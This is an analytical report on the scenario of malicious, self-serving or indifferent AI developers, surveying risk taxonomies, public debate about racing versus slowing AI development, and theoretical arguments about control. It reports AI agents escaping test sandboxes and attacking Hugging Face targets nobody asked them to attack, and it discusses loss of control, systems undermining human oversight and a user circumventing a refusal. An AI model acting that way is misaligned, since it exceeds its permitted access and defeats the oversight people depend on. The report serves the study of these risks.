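# Malicious and indifferent AI developers: the scenario, the evidence and the rules on who builds advanced AI

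## What the scenario supposes about an AI developer

The organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them on very large amounts of data and choose what the training should produce. In the scenario of a malicious or indifferent developer, the people who build an advanced AI system do not mean to benefit humanity, because they are hostile to it, care nothing for it, or want power for themselves. The system may work exactly as they intend, and it need not have feelings or a will of its own. Most research on the gravest risks of AI instead studies whether a system will do what its developers want.

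A developer is the person or organisation that trains an AI system and decides what it should learn to do. A deployer puts the finished system to use, for example in a hospital or a power company, and a user gives it instructions. One organisation can do all three, as an army does when it trains its own targeting software and uses it in war. The developer's choices come first, and everyone else has to work with, or around, the results of that training.

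The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a wider definition of a developer, which covers any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. Including those who adapt models brings in many more people. According to the report, training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few can afford. But some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. Anyone can then run such a model and fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour). Whoever fine-tunes it becomes the developer of the altered version. A malicious developer could therefore be the head of a rich laboratory or a person with a downloaded model, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

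### What a developer might want

| Aim | What the developer wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficent | To make other people's lives better | A laboratory trains a system to find new antibiotics and shares the results |
| Self-serving | Power or wealth, with harm to others as an acceptable price | A company trains a system to ruin its competitors by illegal means |
| Indifferent | Something else; other people's welfare has no weight | A team races to build the cleverest possible system and never asks what it will do to anybody |
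| Successionist | AI in humanity's place, which the developer thinks acceptable or good | A founder trains a system to run itself and hopes that it will inherit the Earth |
| Malicious | Harm to some or all people | A government trains a system to hunt down an ethnic minority |
| Omnicidal | The death of all or nearly all human beings | A doomsday cult trains a system to bring about the end of the world |

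These aims overlap. An omnicidal developer is an extreme case of a malicious one. Self-serving developers range from ordinary monopolists to people planning an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI systems to replace the human supporters it would otherwise need. If nobody could later remove these rulers, the result would be lock-in, where one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change.

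Successionists are the hardest developers to classify as having good or bad aims, because they may sincerely believe that they are doing good. Here, a developer's aims count as good if they include protecting other people's welfare. Successionists who would replace people without their consent fail that test, even if they sincerely believe it is right.

### Aims, obedience and misuse

Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its developer wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. Developers with or without good intentions may succeed or fail at intent alignment, which gives four cases.

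| | The system does what the developer wants | The system does not do what the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer's aims are good** | The intended benefit | Loss of control |
| **The developer's aims are bad** | Deliberate harm by the developer | Loss of control that starts from a bad goal |

Loss of control means that a system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can reliably correct it. It is the most severe kind of failure in its cell, which also includes everyday faults such as a wrong answer. In a case of deliberate harm, by contrast, the system works as its developer intends, so better methods of intent alignment would only make it cause the harm more reliably.

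Loss of control that starts from a bad goal is the least predictable of the four. A dictator might train a system to crush rebels and find that it counts the dictator's own officers as rebels. Such a system already treats people as targets, and the developer's wish to survive no longer restrains it. The training could also fail to instil the bad goal, leaving the system less harmful than its developer hoped.

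The word "alignment" is ambiguous on its own. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that faithfully serves a malicious developer is therefore aligned with its developer but misaligned with society.

The table has no proper cell for misuse, meaning harm that somebody does on purpose with a system that others built. A well-meaning company might build a system that helps chemists, and a customer might use it to make a poison. If the company wanted the system to do whatever customers ask, then the system did what its developer wanted, and the poisoning falls in the same cell as the intended benefit. If the company had trained the system to refuse and the customer got round the refusal, the poisoning is grouped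 with loss of control, although a person was in control the whole time. Misuse depends on the user's aims, but the table records only the developer's, so it needs the user's aims as a third dimension. Adding them also brings in the case of a bad developer with an innocent user, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system without knowing what else its maker trained it to do.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) separates accidents from malicious users and observes that alignment training will often lead a system to refuse a user with harmful intent. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, suggests scrambling a program's code so that outsiders cannot remove its safety check and keep the rest. Both measures depend on the developer choosing to include the safeguard, so neither protects against a developer who never wanted it.

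Some classifications have no clear place for a developer who intends harm. *Astra* (2026), another taxonomy of AI risks, assigns responsibility to the AI system when a failure is intrinsic to the design, and to the end user when harm results from intentional human action. Both descriptions apply when a developer designs a system to do harm.

### Indifferent people and indifferent machines

An indifferent developer is a person who could have asked what the system would do to other people and did not, or who knew and carried on. This is easy to confuse with an indifferent machine, whose objective leaves people out and which harms them only as a by-product. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a dangerous system need be neither conscious nor hostile. Depending on its objective and surroundings, more resources, longer operation or greater freedom of action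 may simply help it finish a task. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) likewise write in *Unethical Research* that an unfriendly system need only be "neutral to our needs".

An indifferent developer does not imply an indifferent AI, or the reverse. A devoted doctor can build an indifferent AI by specifying its goal badly, and a developer who cares about nobody can build a considerate one because customers will pay for it.

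Critch and Russell tell a story in which first a firm's software and then the firm itself is indifferent to harming users. The fictional firm, X-corp, has software that automatically tries out variations of its product and keeps those that bring in users. The software learns to make users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. The firm becomes indifferent too when some employees complain and it keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot make sense of the testing system and finds no fault, and the firm goes on harming its users.

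That turning point matches a distinction in the classification behind the story. Critch and Russell sort harms by asking in turn whether a unified group created the system, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk to society, whether they intended harm, and whether they acted for a state. Creators who did not foresee the harm made a mistake. Creators who foresaw it and went ahead without wanting it fall under "willful indifference". A developer can therefore cross from error into indifference just by learning what the system does and leaving it unchanged. The category also covers self-serving developers, since Critch and Russell describe the harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal such as profit or influence.

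A machine's indifference is a problem for engineers, but Critch and Russell look mainly to professional codes, regulators, political pressure and law to address a developer's indifference. They give a supporting role to AI systems that an auditor can understand.

### How a system becomes dangerous

The developer's intentions are only one route to a dangerous system. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to set out all the routes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, using a table of eight cells sorted by cause and timing. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, the environment may make it dangerous, for example through a hardware fault, or the danger may arise independently when a system modifies itself. Each of these four causes can act before or after deployment, and he grants that in real cases one may act at both stages.

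A power grid, which is not one of his own examples, illustrates the cells. Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a national grid, and one winter night it cuts off a city.

- On purpose, before deployment: the developer trained the system to cut off that city when told to.
- On purpose, after deployment: the developer delivered a sound system, and an intruder later changed its goal.
- By mistake, before deployment: the developer rewarded the system for low running costs and gave no weight to keeping homes warm.
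- By mistake, after deployment: an engineer in the control room gave a hasty order to protect the equipment at any cost.
- From the environment, after deployment: a cosmic ray flipped a single bit in the hardware, an event that Yampolskiy does list and calls highly rare.
- Independently, after deployment: the system rewrote its own program and arrived at a version that no longer gave the city's needs any weight.

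The residents sit in the same dark every time. The cell tells an investigator whom to look for, if anybody, and what to repair.

Yampolskiy's table records when a harmful act took place but not who committed it, so it does not quite tell an investigator whether the developer was malicious. The category "on purpose, before deployment" also includes sabotage by a programmer, tester or janitor, and tampering by hackers who break into a project before its release. In those cases the developer is a victim. A malicious developer who waits a year and then sends a power grid a harmful update belongs under "after deployment", the same category as an outside intruder.

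Intention raises two further difficulties. Yampolskiy remarks that the West would consider a system malevolent if the Islamic State had correctly built it to enforce Sharia law, and that the Islamic State would consider a Western system for enforcing liberal democracy malevolent. He classifies both as design mistakes, which is odd because both do exactly what their makers intended. Critch and Russell object that his scheme assumes a system's creators share a single intention. Several systems with different objectives may together cause harm that nobody intended, so the first question in Critch and Russell's own scheme is whether any unified group is accountable.

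Yampolskiy's main thesis is that an AI system someone deliberately made malevolent is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can include every other type of unsafe component. He is right about the range of harm such a designer could do, but his argument doesn't establish how often such designers will appear or how competent they will be. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that his taxonomy covers paths to danger regardless of their likelihood or the severity of the damage. His reply to sceptics is a better argument. They say that the predicted dangers are side effects of particular implementations and may never appear in real systems, but this objection doesn't apply to a system designed to be dangerous.

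Later writers kept the idea but changed the categories. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) uses a simplified table of four, divided by intent (on purpose or by mistake) and timing (before or after deployment). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the scheme for a database that by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A malicious developer fits the categories human, intentional and pre-deployment. So does an indifferent developer who foresaw the harm, because the repository counts a risk as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which makes the database unsuited to distinguishing malice from indifference.

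### Who might try, and what would help them

Yampolskiy returned to deliberate malice a year after his taxonomy, this time with Federico Pistono, an independent researcher. They justified the work by pointing to computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses as well as defences so that defenders know what to guard against. Hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a safe machine, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how somebody might make a malevolent one. They left out any non-obvious detail that would help a wrongdoer and could not be fixed quickly.

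"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" lists eleven kinds of possible perpetrator and describes the list as far from comprehensive. It includes militaries, governments, corporations, "villains" bent on world domination, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, people who want to die, psychopaths seeking fame, and criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame. It also includes two less obvious groups: people who deny that AI is dangerous and ignore precautions to prove it, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

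Only the cults on this list plainly want everyone dead. Most of the rest are self-serving, and the deniers mean no harm. Pistono and Yampolskiy similarly write that a desire to control certain groups, or to gain an advantage over someone, is enough to make somebody want a malevolent system. The list mixes developers with users. A hacker is more likely to take over an existing system than to train one, and most lone individuals can't afford to train the most capable systems, though they can afford to fine-tune an open-weight model. Pistono and Yampolskiy say the number of such people and how often they will try are what matter, but they estimate neither.

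They argue that the absence of independent review and secrecy both favour such a project. They propose that a board of experts examine each research proposal and judge whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine able to solve problems in any domain. They think the board would be very unlikely to stop such work but could limit it or slow it down, so a group with bad intentions is better off without one. Secrecy helps because a project on closed, proprietary software can proceed almost unobserved, protected by copyright, patents, trade secrets or an appeal to national security.

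The case for review rests on an analogy with restrictions on human cloning and biochemical weapons, not on evidence from any actual AI project. The case against secrecy is weaker, because Pistono and Yampolskiy partly withdraw it. They concede that people who lack the skill to build their own system may be able to use published code to turn a safe system into a malevolent one, and they do not know how to prevent this. Openness therefore helps people with a grudge, even though secrecy protects rich laboratories with something to hide. Which group is more dangerous depends on how many of each there are and how much harm each could do, and the argument against secrecy does not establish either.

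### The malicious developer in the *International AI Safety Report*

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions category covers unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and affect the labour market and human autonomy.

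The malicious developer fits none of these neatly. Their glossary defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. That definition covers a developer who personally uses the system against the public. It fits less well when the developer builds in the harm and leaves others to run the system without knowing about it. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, so a system that hurts people because its developer wanted it to has not malfunctioned.

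Bengio and colleagues discuss the malicious developer under malfunctions, as part of loss of control. They acknowledge that somebody could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either from malice or from a belief, close to successionism, that less human control would be desirable. People who grow attached to AI systems, they add, may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. They regard it as significantly uncertain how widespread these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems to undermine control. The more common concern, according to Bengio and colleagues, is a misaligned system that undermines control without anyone designing or instructing it to.

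## How the scenario is used in public argument

Researchers who classify AI risks have trouble placing the malicious developer, but investors, executives and campaigners often talk about bad developers. Some do so to argue that AI needs few special restrictions or that the right people should build it quickly, and others respond that nobody should build it at all. A fourth approach looks at developers' actions rather than their motives.

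### The danger is bad people, not machines

On 6 June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI will save the world*. He dismissed four of five common fears about AI, including the fear that it will come to life and kill us. He accepted the fifth, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reprinted: "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things." By bad people he meant criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He added that fire and rocks have always had good and bad uses too.

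Andreessen argued that an AI system is a tool with no aims of its own, that some people will use it to do harm, and that other people with tools at least as good can stop them. From this he concluded that AI companies should build as fast as they can while governments and companies use AI against the harms, but that AI companies should not be allowed to form a government-protected cartel.

The argument depends mostly on the belief that the defenders will win. Without it, the other two premises support more control, because if a tool is only as good as its owner, there is reason to be careful about who owns it. Brian Kateman, co-founder of a charity that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, started from nearly the same ideas in March 2024 but reached a very different conclusion from Andreessen's. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, he wrote that people should worry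 more about AI that does what humans want, and asked readers to imagine a system aligned with Vladimir Putin's or Kim Jong Un's idea of a perfect world. He also gave the more familiar example of factory farming. Large meat and fish producers are already testing systems that feed, monitor and control animals, and a fully obedient AI could extend the cruelty of factory farming with fewer people present to object. Kateman proposes AI that takes into account every being able to feel pleasure or pain, but like other safeguards, this depends on a developer who wants it.

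Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected the defenders to win. In January 2024 a journalist asked him what would happen if a human with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist* quotes him as answering "it's my good AI against your bad AI". LeCun said smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that people can buy a gun anywhere in the United States.

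The interviewer had the stronger argument. Police forces succeed largely because they are numerous and organised and most people cooperate with them, and rarely because they have better guns than criminals. LeCun also assumes that the good side has the smarter AI. If the developer with the best system is malicious, LeCun's reasoning implies that the bad AI will take down the good ones.

LeCun's trust in the good side comes partly from his view of human nature. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he agreed with Fridman that people are fundamentally good and said that many "doomers" are doomers because they think otherwise. He may be right about most people, but their goodness protects others much less when one person with a capable AI system can commit a crime than when the crime needs many willing participants.

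Both men have kept to their positions. In a later interview, Andreessen described regulation, policy and infrastructure as the main barriers to progress, according to a16z's summary, *American Dynamism*. Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed such incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their systems. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, as Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, says they did. If his description is accurate,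 the incident counts against the premise that only people supply the bad aims.

### Responsible builders must get there first

Near the end of his essay, Andreessen called Chinese rather than Western dominance of AI a greater risk than criminals and terrorists. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote about authoritarian rivals in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024) quotes the article at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. Altman wrote that the world could have AI led by the United States and its allies that spreads the benefits, or authoritarian AI that regimes use to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he added. He warned that authoritarian governments with the lead could force American companies to hand over user data and could develop new cyberweapons. He wanted tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports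 and foreign investment, and shared international norms.

Amodei's best-known essay of 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was mainly about the benefits AI could bring. He later described it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as an attempt to imagine a civilisation that had dealt with the risks and used powerful AI to improve everybody's life. His company, Anthropic, writes more bluntly that democracies must lead in AI, and that their substantial lead in computing power gives them the means. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* covers another Amodei essay from June 2026.

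The case for racing needs all of these premises:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company or country decides.
- Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
- Some of the likely winners would use that advantage to oppress or threaten others.
- We would use it better.
- The winner will be able to make the system do what the winner wants.

People who argue for beating a dangerous rival to advanced AI spend most of their time on the rival and little on control, yet their argument depends most on control. The winner's good intentions make no difference if the winner can't direct the system. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics no longer matter much. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply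 stop while China continues.

The premises about the rival have critics too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a country's authoritarianism is about how it treats its own people, and does not show that it threatens anyone else. It is fair to ask for more argument here, although Altman's warning about user data and cyberweapons provides some.

Every competitor can also claim that it would use AI better than its rivals. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposals of September 2026 as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese developer who believes this can make the same argument for racing against the United States that an American developer could make for racing against China.

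#### What Altman and Amodei said in 2026

In 2026 both men called for slower progress. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to adapt. In the same interview, summarised in Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*, he said he was "terrified" that people would use real fears about AI to reserve it for a small group.

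By September 2026, Sam Altman was arguing that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he named two ways for AI to go catastrophically wrong: humanity loses control to AI, or one person or company uses it to impose a worldview on everyone else. In 2024 he had seen no third option, but now he spoke of a "narrow middle path" between these dangers. His idea of the bad developer had also widened from an authoritarian government or movement, as in his 2024 article, to include American laboratories. Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* reports that on 30 November he went further and asked for limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) may become relative to people.

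In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) changed his position on speed and called it reckless to develop AI too fast. He still argued that holding back from the technology either denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the pace, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He also backed restrictions on chip sales to China so that the slowdown would not let it overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

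In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company's "Race to the Top" means a responsible company sets an example and the market pushes others to follow. He denied that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. For instance, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Yet he also repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He can achieve both aims only if the democracies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead for caution.

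Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if China's rulers seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. This is the best reply to the case for racing, because it accepts that China may be dangerous and still gives a reason not to hurry. Its weakness is that if the talks collapse, the United States returns to the race with a smaller lead.

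The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when a company races in order to set a good example, it encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example.

Politicians may keep arguing for racing even when executives have doubts. US President Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

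### It makes no difference who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known opponents of racing to build advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's companion website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* rejects the proposal that the good guys should hurry to stay in front. It argues that an AI does not take on its developers' preferences just because they built it: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

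The argument is that present methods do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Finding methods that do would normally take a lot of trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. AI engineers also lack the scientific understanding to get it right at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, though they neglected the manuals. Nobody has written a comparable manual for AI. The conclusion is that the system will end up with goals its builder did not choose and everyone will die, whoever builds it first.

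This argument depends on one engineering claim, that nobody can make a superintelligence obey. If that is true, the developer's character doesn't affect the outcome, because neither a tyrant seeking power nor a philanthropist seeking cures could control the system.

Ben Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, disputes that claim. Goertzel edited the book *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2005 and is building a system of his own, so he has a stake in the answer. He accepts that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but argues that developers will instead start from some version of human values and give the system the purpose of serving at least some humans. In his view, the system's design, owners and early uses will all shape what it becomes, and people can change all of these. As evidence, he points out that training already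 meaningfully influences how today's language models behave.

Influence over a chatbot is weak evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares only need to deny that a superintelligence can be controlled. Goertzel also argues that more intelligent creatures tend to be more compassionate, citing mammals and reptiles. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because owners matter less than he says if compassion comes with intelligence. And if owners do shape the system's values, a malicious owner can give it malicious ones, so malicious developers are again a serious problem.

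Goertzel warns that fear could drive AI development underground, into the hands of "the least scrupulous actors", or give control to a small elite. He proposes open development by thousands or millions of contributors, so that no single owner controls it. He says less about the possibility that someone could take the openly developed system and retrain it in private.

The claim that it makes no difference who builds AI applies only to superintelligence. A reader who commented under Goertzel's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book also limits the claim to systems built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Zvi, who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. Developers have to want those safeguards, so even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence,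 it matters now who builds the systems that come before it.

### The factual question between them

The case for racing and the claim that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence cannot both be right. Racing is worthwhile only if the system will do what the winner intends, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that no developer's system will. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the first developer of a superintelligence will be able to control it. Both could be wrong, for example if developers can control their systems but no likely rival would do much harm with one.

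Let *p* be the chance that the winner controls the system, and *w* the chance that a responsible developer wins. Score a superintelligence under responsible control as 1, an uncontrolled one as 0, and one under a bad developer's control as *b*. The expected score is then:

*p* × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *b*)

If *p* is 0, the score is 0 whoever wins, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain. If *p* is 1 however fast people work, the score depends only on who wins, and hurrying raises it. Between these extremes, hurrying raises *w* but may lower *p*.

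In an invented example, the responsible developers' chance of winning (*w*) is 0.5 without a rush and 0.8 with one, while the chance that superintelligence can be controlled (*p*) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If a bad developer's superintelligence has a value (*b*) of 0.2, the calm approach scores 0.48 and the rush 0.42, so rushing makes the expected outcome worse even though it improves the responsible developers' chance of winning. But somebody who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction should give *b* a negative value. At −0.5, the calm approach scores 0.20 and the rush 0.35, so the rush is better. The case for racing therefore gets stronger as the rival gets more malicious, provided that control is possible at all.

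The physicist Max Tegmark made the opposite judgement in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an April 2023 article on the many ways people avoid thinking about superintelligence. Tegmark (2023) mocked the idea that losing control to Chinese minds would be scarier than losing it to alien digital ones. He thought the contest was probably "a suicide race". In the terms of the calculation, he put *p* low and did not think *b* was below 0.

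Much of the disagreement in 2026 was about time. A developer who can't control a superintelligence today might learn how, but would have to do so before the worst rival catches up.

| Time needed to learn control | What follows | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the lead | The leader can slow down and still finish first | Amodei |
| More than the lead | Only an agreement with rivals gives enough time | Lifland |
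| No amount of work on present methods is enough | Winning is worthless, so nobody should build it | If Anyone Builds It |

Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. No one has yet controlled a superintelligence, so both are extrapolating from weaker systems.

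### Judge conduct, not intentions

In his article, Tegmark also argues about AI developers without deciding which ones are good. He wrote that he believed the leaders of the big AI companies "have the best intentions". He then listed four things that conventional wisdom says nobody should do with powerful AI, and accused the industry of doing all four. He blamed competition for making it hard for well-meaning leaders to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure.

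The argument has three premises. The first is that some actions make an AI system more dangerous whatever the motive, the second is that outsiders can observe actions more easily than motives, and the third is that careless and malicious developers take the same dangerous actions. If the third holds, rules about those actions will catch both kinds of developer. Tegmark's case against the industry needs only the first two. Applying his list to a malicious developer also requires the third, which fits some of the four items better than others.

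| Tegmark's rule | His reason | A careless developer | A malicious developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't teach it to code | Coding helps it improve itself | Breaks the rule, because coding tools sell | Breaks it, to get a more capable system |
| Don't connect it to the internet | It could learn to manipulate people and gain power | Breaks it, to make a more useful product | May keep it until the system is ready |
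| Don't give it a public API (an interface for other people's programs) | Bad actors could build it into their own code | Breaks it, because customers pay | May well keep it, to avoid attention |
| Don't start an arms race | Everyone would put speed before safety | Breaks it by announcing each advance | May keep it by working in secret |

The last two columns are guesses about incentives, but they suggest that a patient malicious developer could look better on this list than a well-meaning company does. A private project with no customers, no announcements and no internet connection would break only the rule about coding. Tegmark wrote the list with companies that sold their systems publicly in mind, and it works well against them. His rule about public interfaces addresses malicious users, such as the people who had already told a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model to destroy humanity.

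The list leaves out some ways a malicious developer would behave differently. A careless company might skip a safety test, while a malicious one might run it and hide the result, or use it to check that the harmful behaviour works. A malicious developer would also deliberately train in the dangerous abilities that a careless one leaves in by accident. The difference may be clearest after a warning, because a careless developer has a reason to fix the problem. An indifferent developer might fix it too, if leaving it cost money.

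So the best reply to Tegmark is that his approach is sound but needs a different list, with more about secrecy, training and the response to warnings. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal would see some of this, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic volunteered for such inspection, but a developer with something to hide would not, so malicious developers would be inspected only where somebody could compel them to accept it.

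Judging conduct still has a practical advantage, because regulators don't have to prove a developer's state of mind. Tegmark's short list has also held up well. He put coding first because it would help AI systems improve themselves, and in September 2026 Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

### How the villain misleads

Vivid descriptions of malicious developers make other developers look safe by comparison. In 2024, Altman presented a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, which did not clearly account for an American company moving too fast. Yet agents at Altman's own company carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He describes the attack as the work of misaligned agents, not a malicious developer.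 Someone who considered only whether a company's leaders were malicious would have found no cause for concern at either company.

The idea of a malicious developer can also make the whole subject of AI risk sound like fiction. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. He added that building AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. The comparison is reasonable for developers who want their systems to be safe, but it offers little reassurance about a developer who would ignore the standards.

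Tegmark tried to keep film villains out of the discussion by giving an example of harm without hostility. People wiped out the West African black rhino, but not because they hated rhinos. He meant this as a comparison with machines, but it also fits indifferent developers.

Sceptics sometimes accuse developers of spreading fear for gain. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun told students in Paris in September 2026 that the warnings serve partly to wrap the people who make them in an ethical cloak. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Doug Belshaw (2026) took a LeCun speech at the United Nations to mean that people exaggerate the dangers, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source competitors. In this report's terms, the accusation is against self-serving developers. It may be true of some companies and is a good reason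 to check their claims, but a company can profit from a warning that is also correct.

LeCun's remarks show how easily people can confuse a malicious machine with a malicious developer. In Seoul he dismissed the idea of a machine that takes over by itself. In 2024, when the interviewer asked about a person who programs an AI to dominate others, he granted that somebody might do it deliberately and predicted that better AI would stop them.

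## Theoretical arguments about what a malicious developer could achieve

LeCun assumed that somebody could program an AI to dominate others. Philosophers and computer scientists have examined that assumption more closely, asking whether a very capable system would pursue a cruel goal, whether such a goal is easier to instil than a kind one, and whether the outcome would be worse than a careless developer's mistake. They are mostly reasoning about machines that do not yet exist, so their conclusions depend heavily on their premises.

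### Would the system obey?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, as writing that artificial minds could have goals "as bizarre by our lights as sand-grain-counting or paperclip-maximizing". Anyone who agrees with Goertzel that more intelligent creatures tend to be more compassionate might hope that a superintelligence would refuse to serve a murderer, but the thesis gives a reason not to rely on this.

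The thesis is easy to accept if intelligence is just skill at achieving objectives. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the *TASRA* classification with Critch, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that AI researchers have generally used this definition. He traces it to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends. Philosophers who believe that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them can reject the definition and argue that a real superintelligence would see that cruelty is wrong and stop.

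But the whole thesis needn't be true for a malicious developer to build a dangerous system, because it is enough that a capable system can have one harmful goal. Many able people have been cruel, so the combination is clearly possible at human level. Those who expect intelligence to bring kindness have to argue that cruelty becomes impossible somewhere above that level, and Goertzel's comparison of mammals with reptiles doesn't show where. However, the thesis is only about whether a capable system with a cruel goal is possible, not how hard it would be to train.

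Russell's own proposal for safe AI shows why methods of control are available to anyone. He wants a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person in charge and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

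- Carry out the plan at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Ask first, so that the person can allow a good plan and stop a bad one: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by asking. More generally, if *U* is the plan's value to the person, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never below either 0 or the average of *U*. This assumes that the person knows what they want and that asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff.

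The calculation doesn't require the person to be good. If the person in charge is a warlord and the plan is to burn a village, +10 is the plan's value to the warlord. The robot will check whether he really wants the village burned, and will burn it if he says yes.

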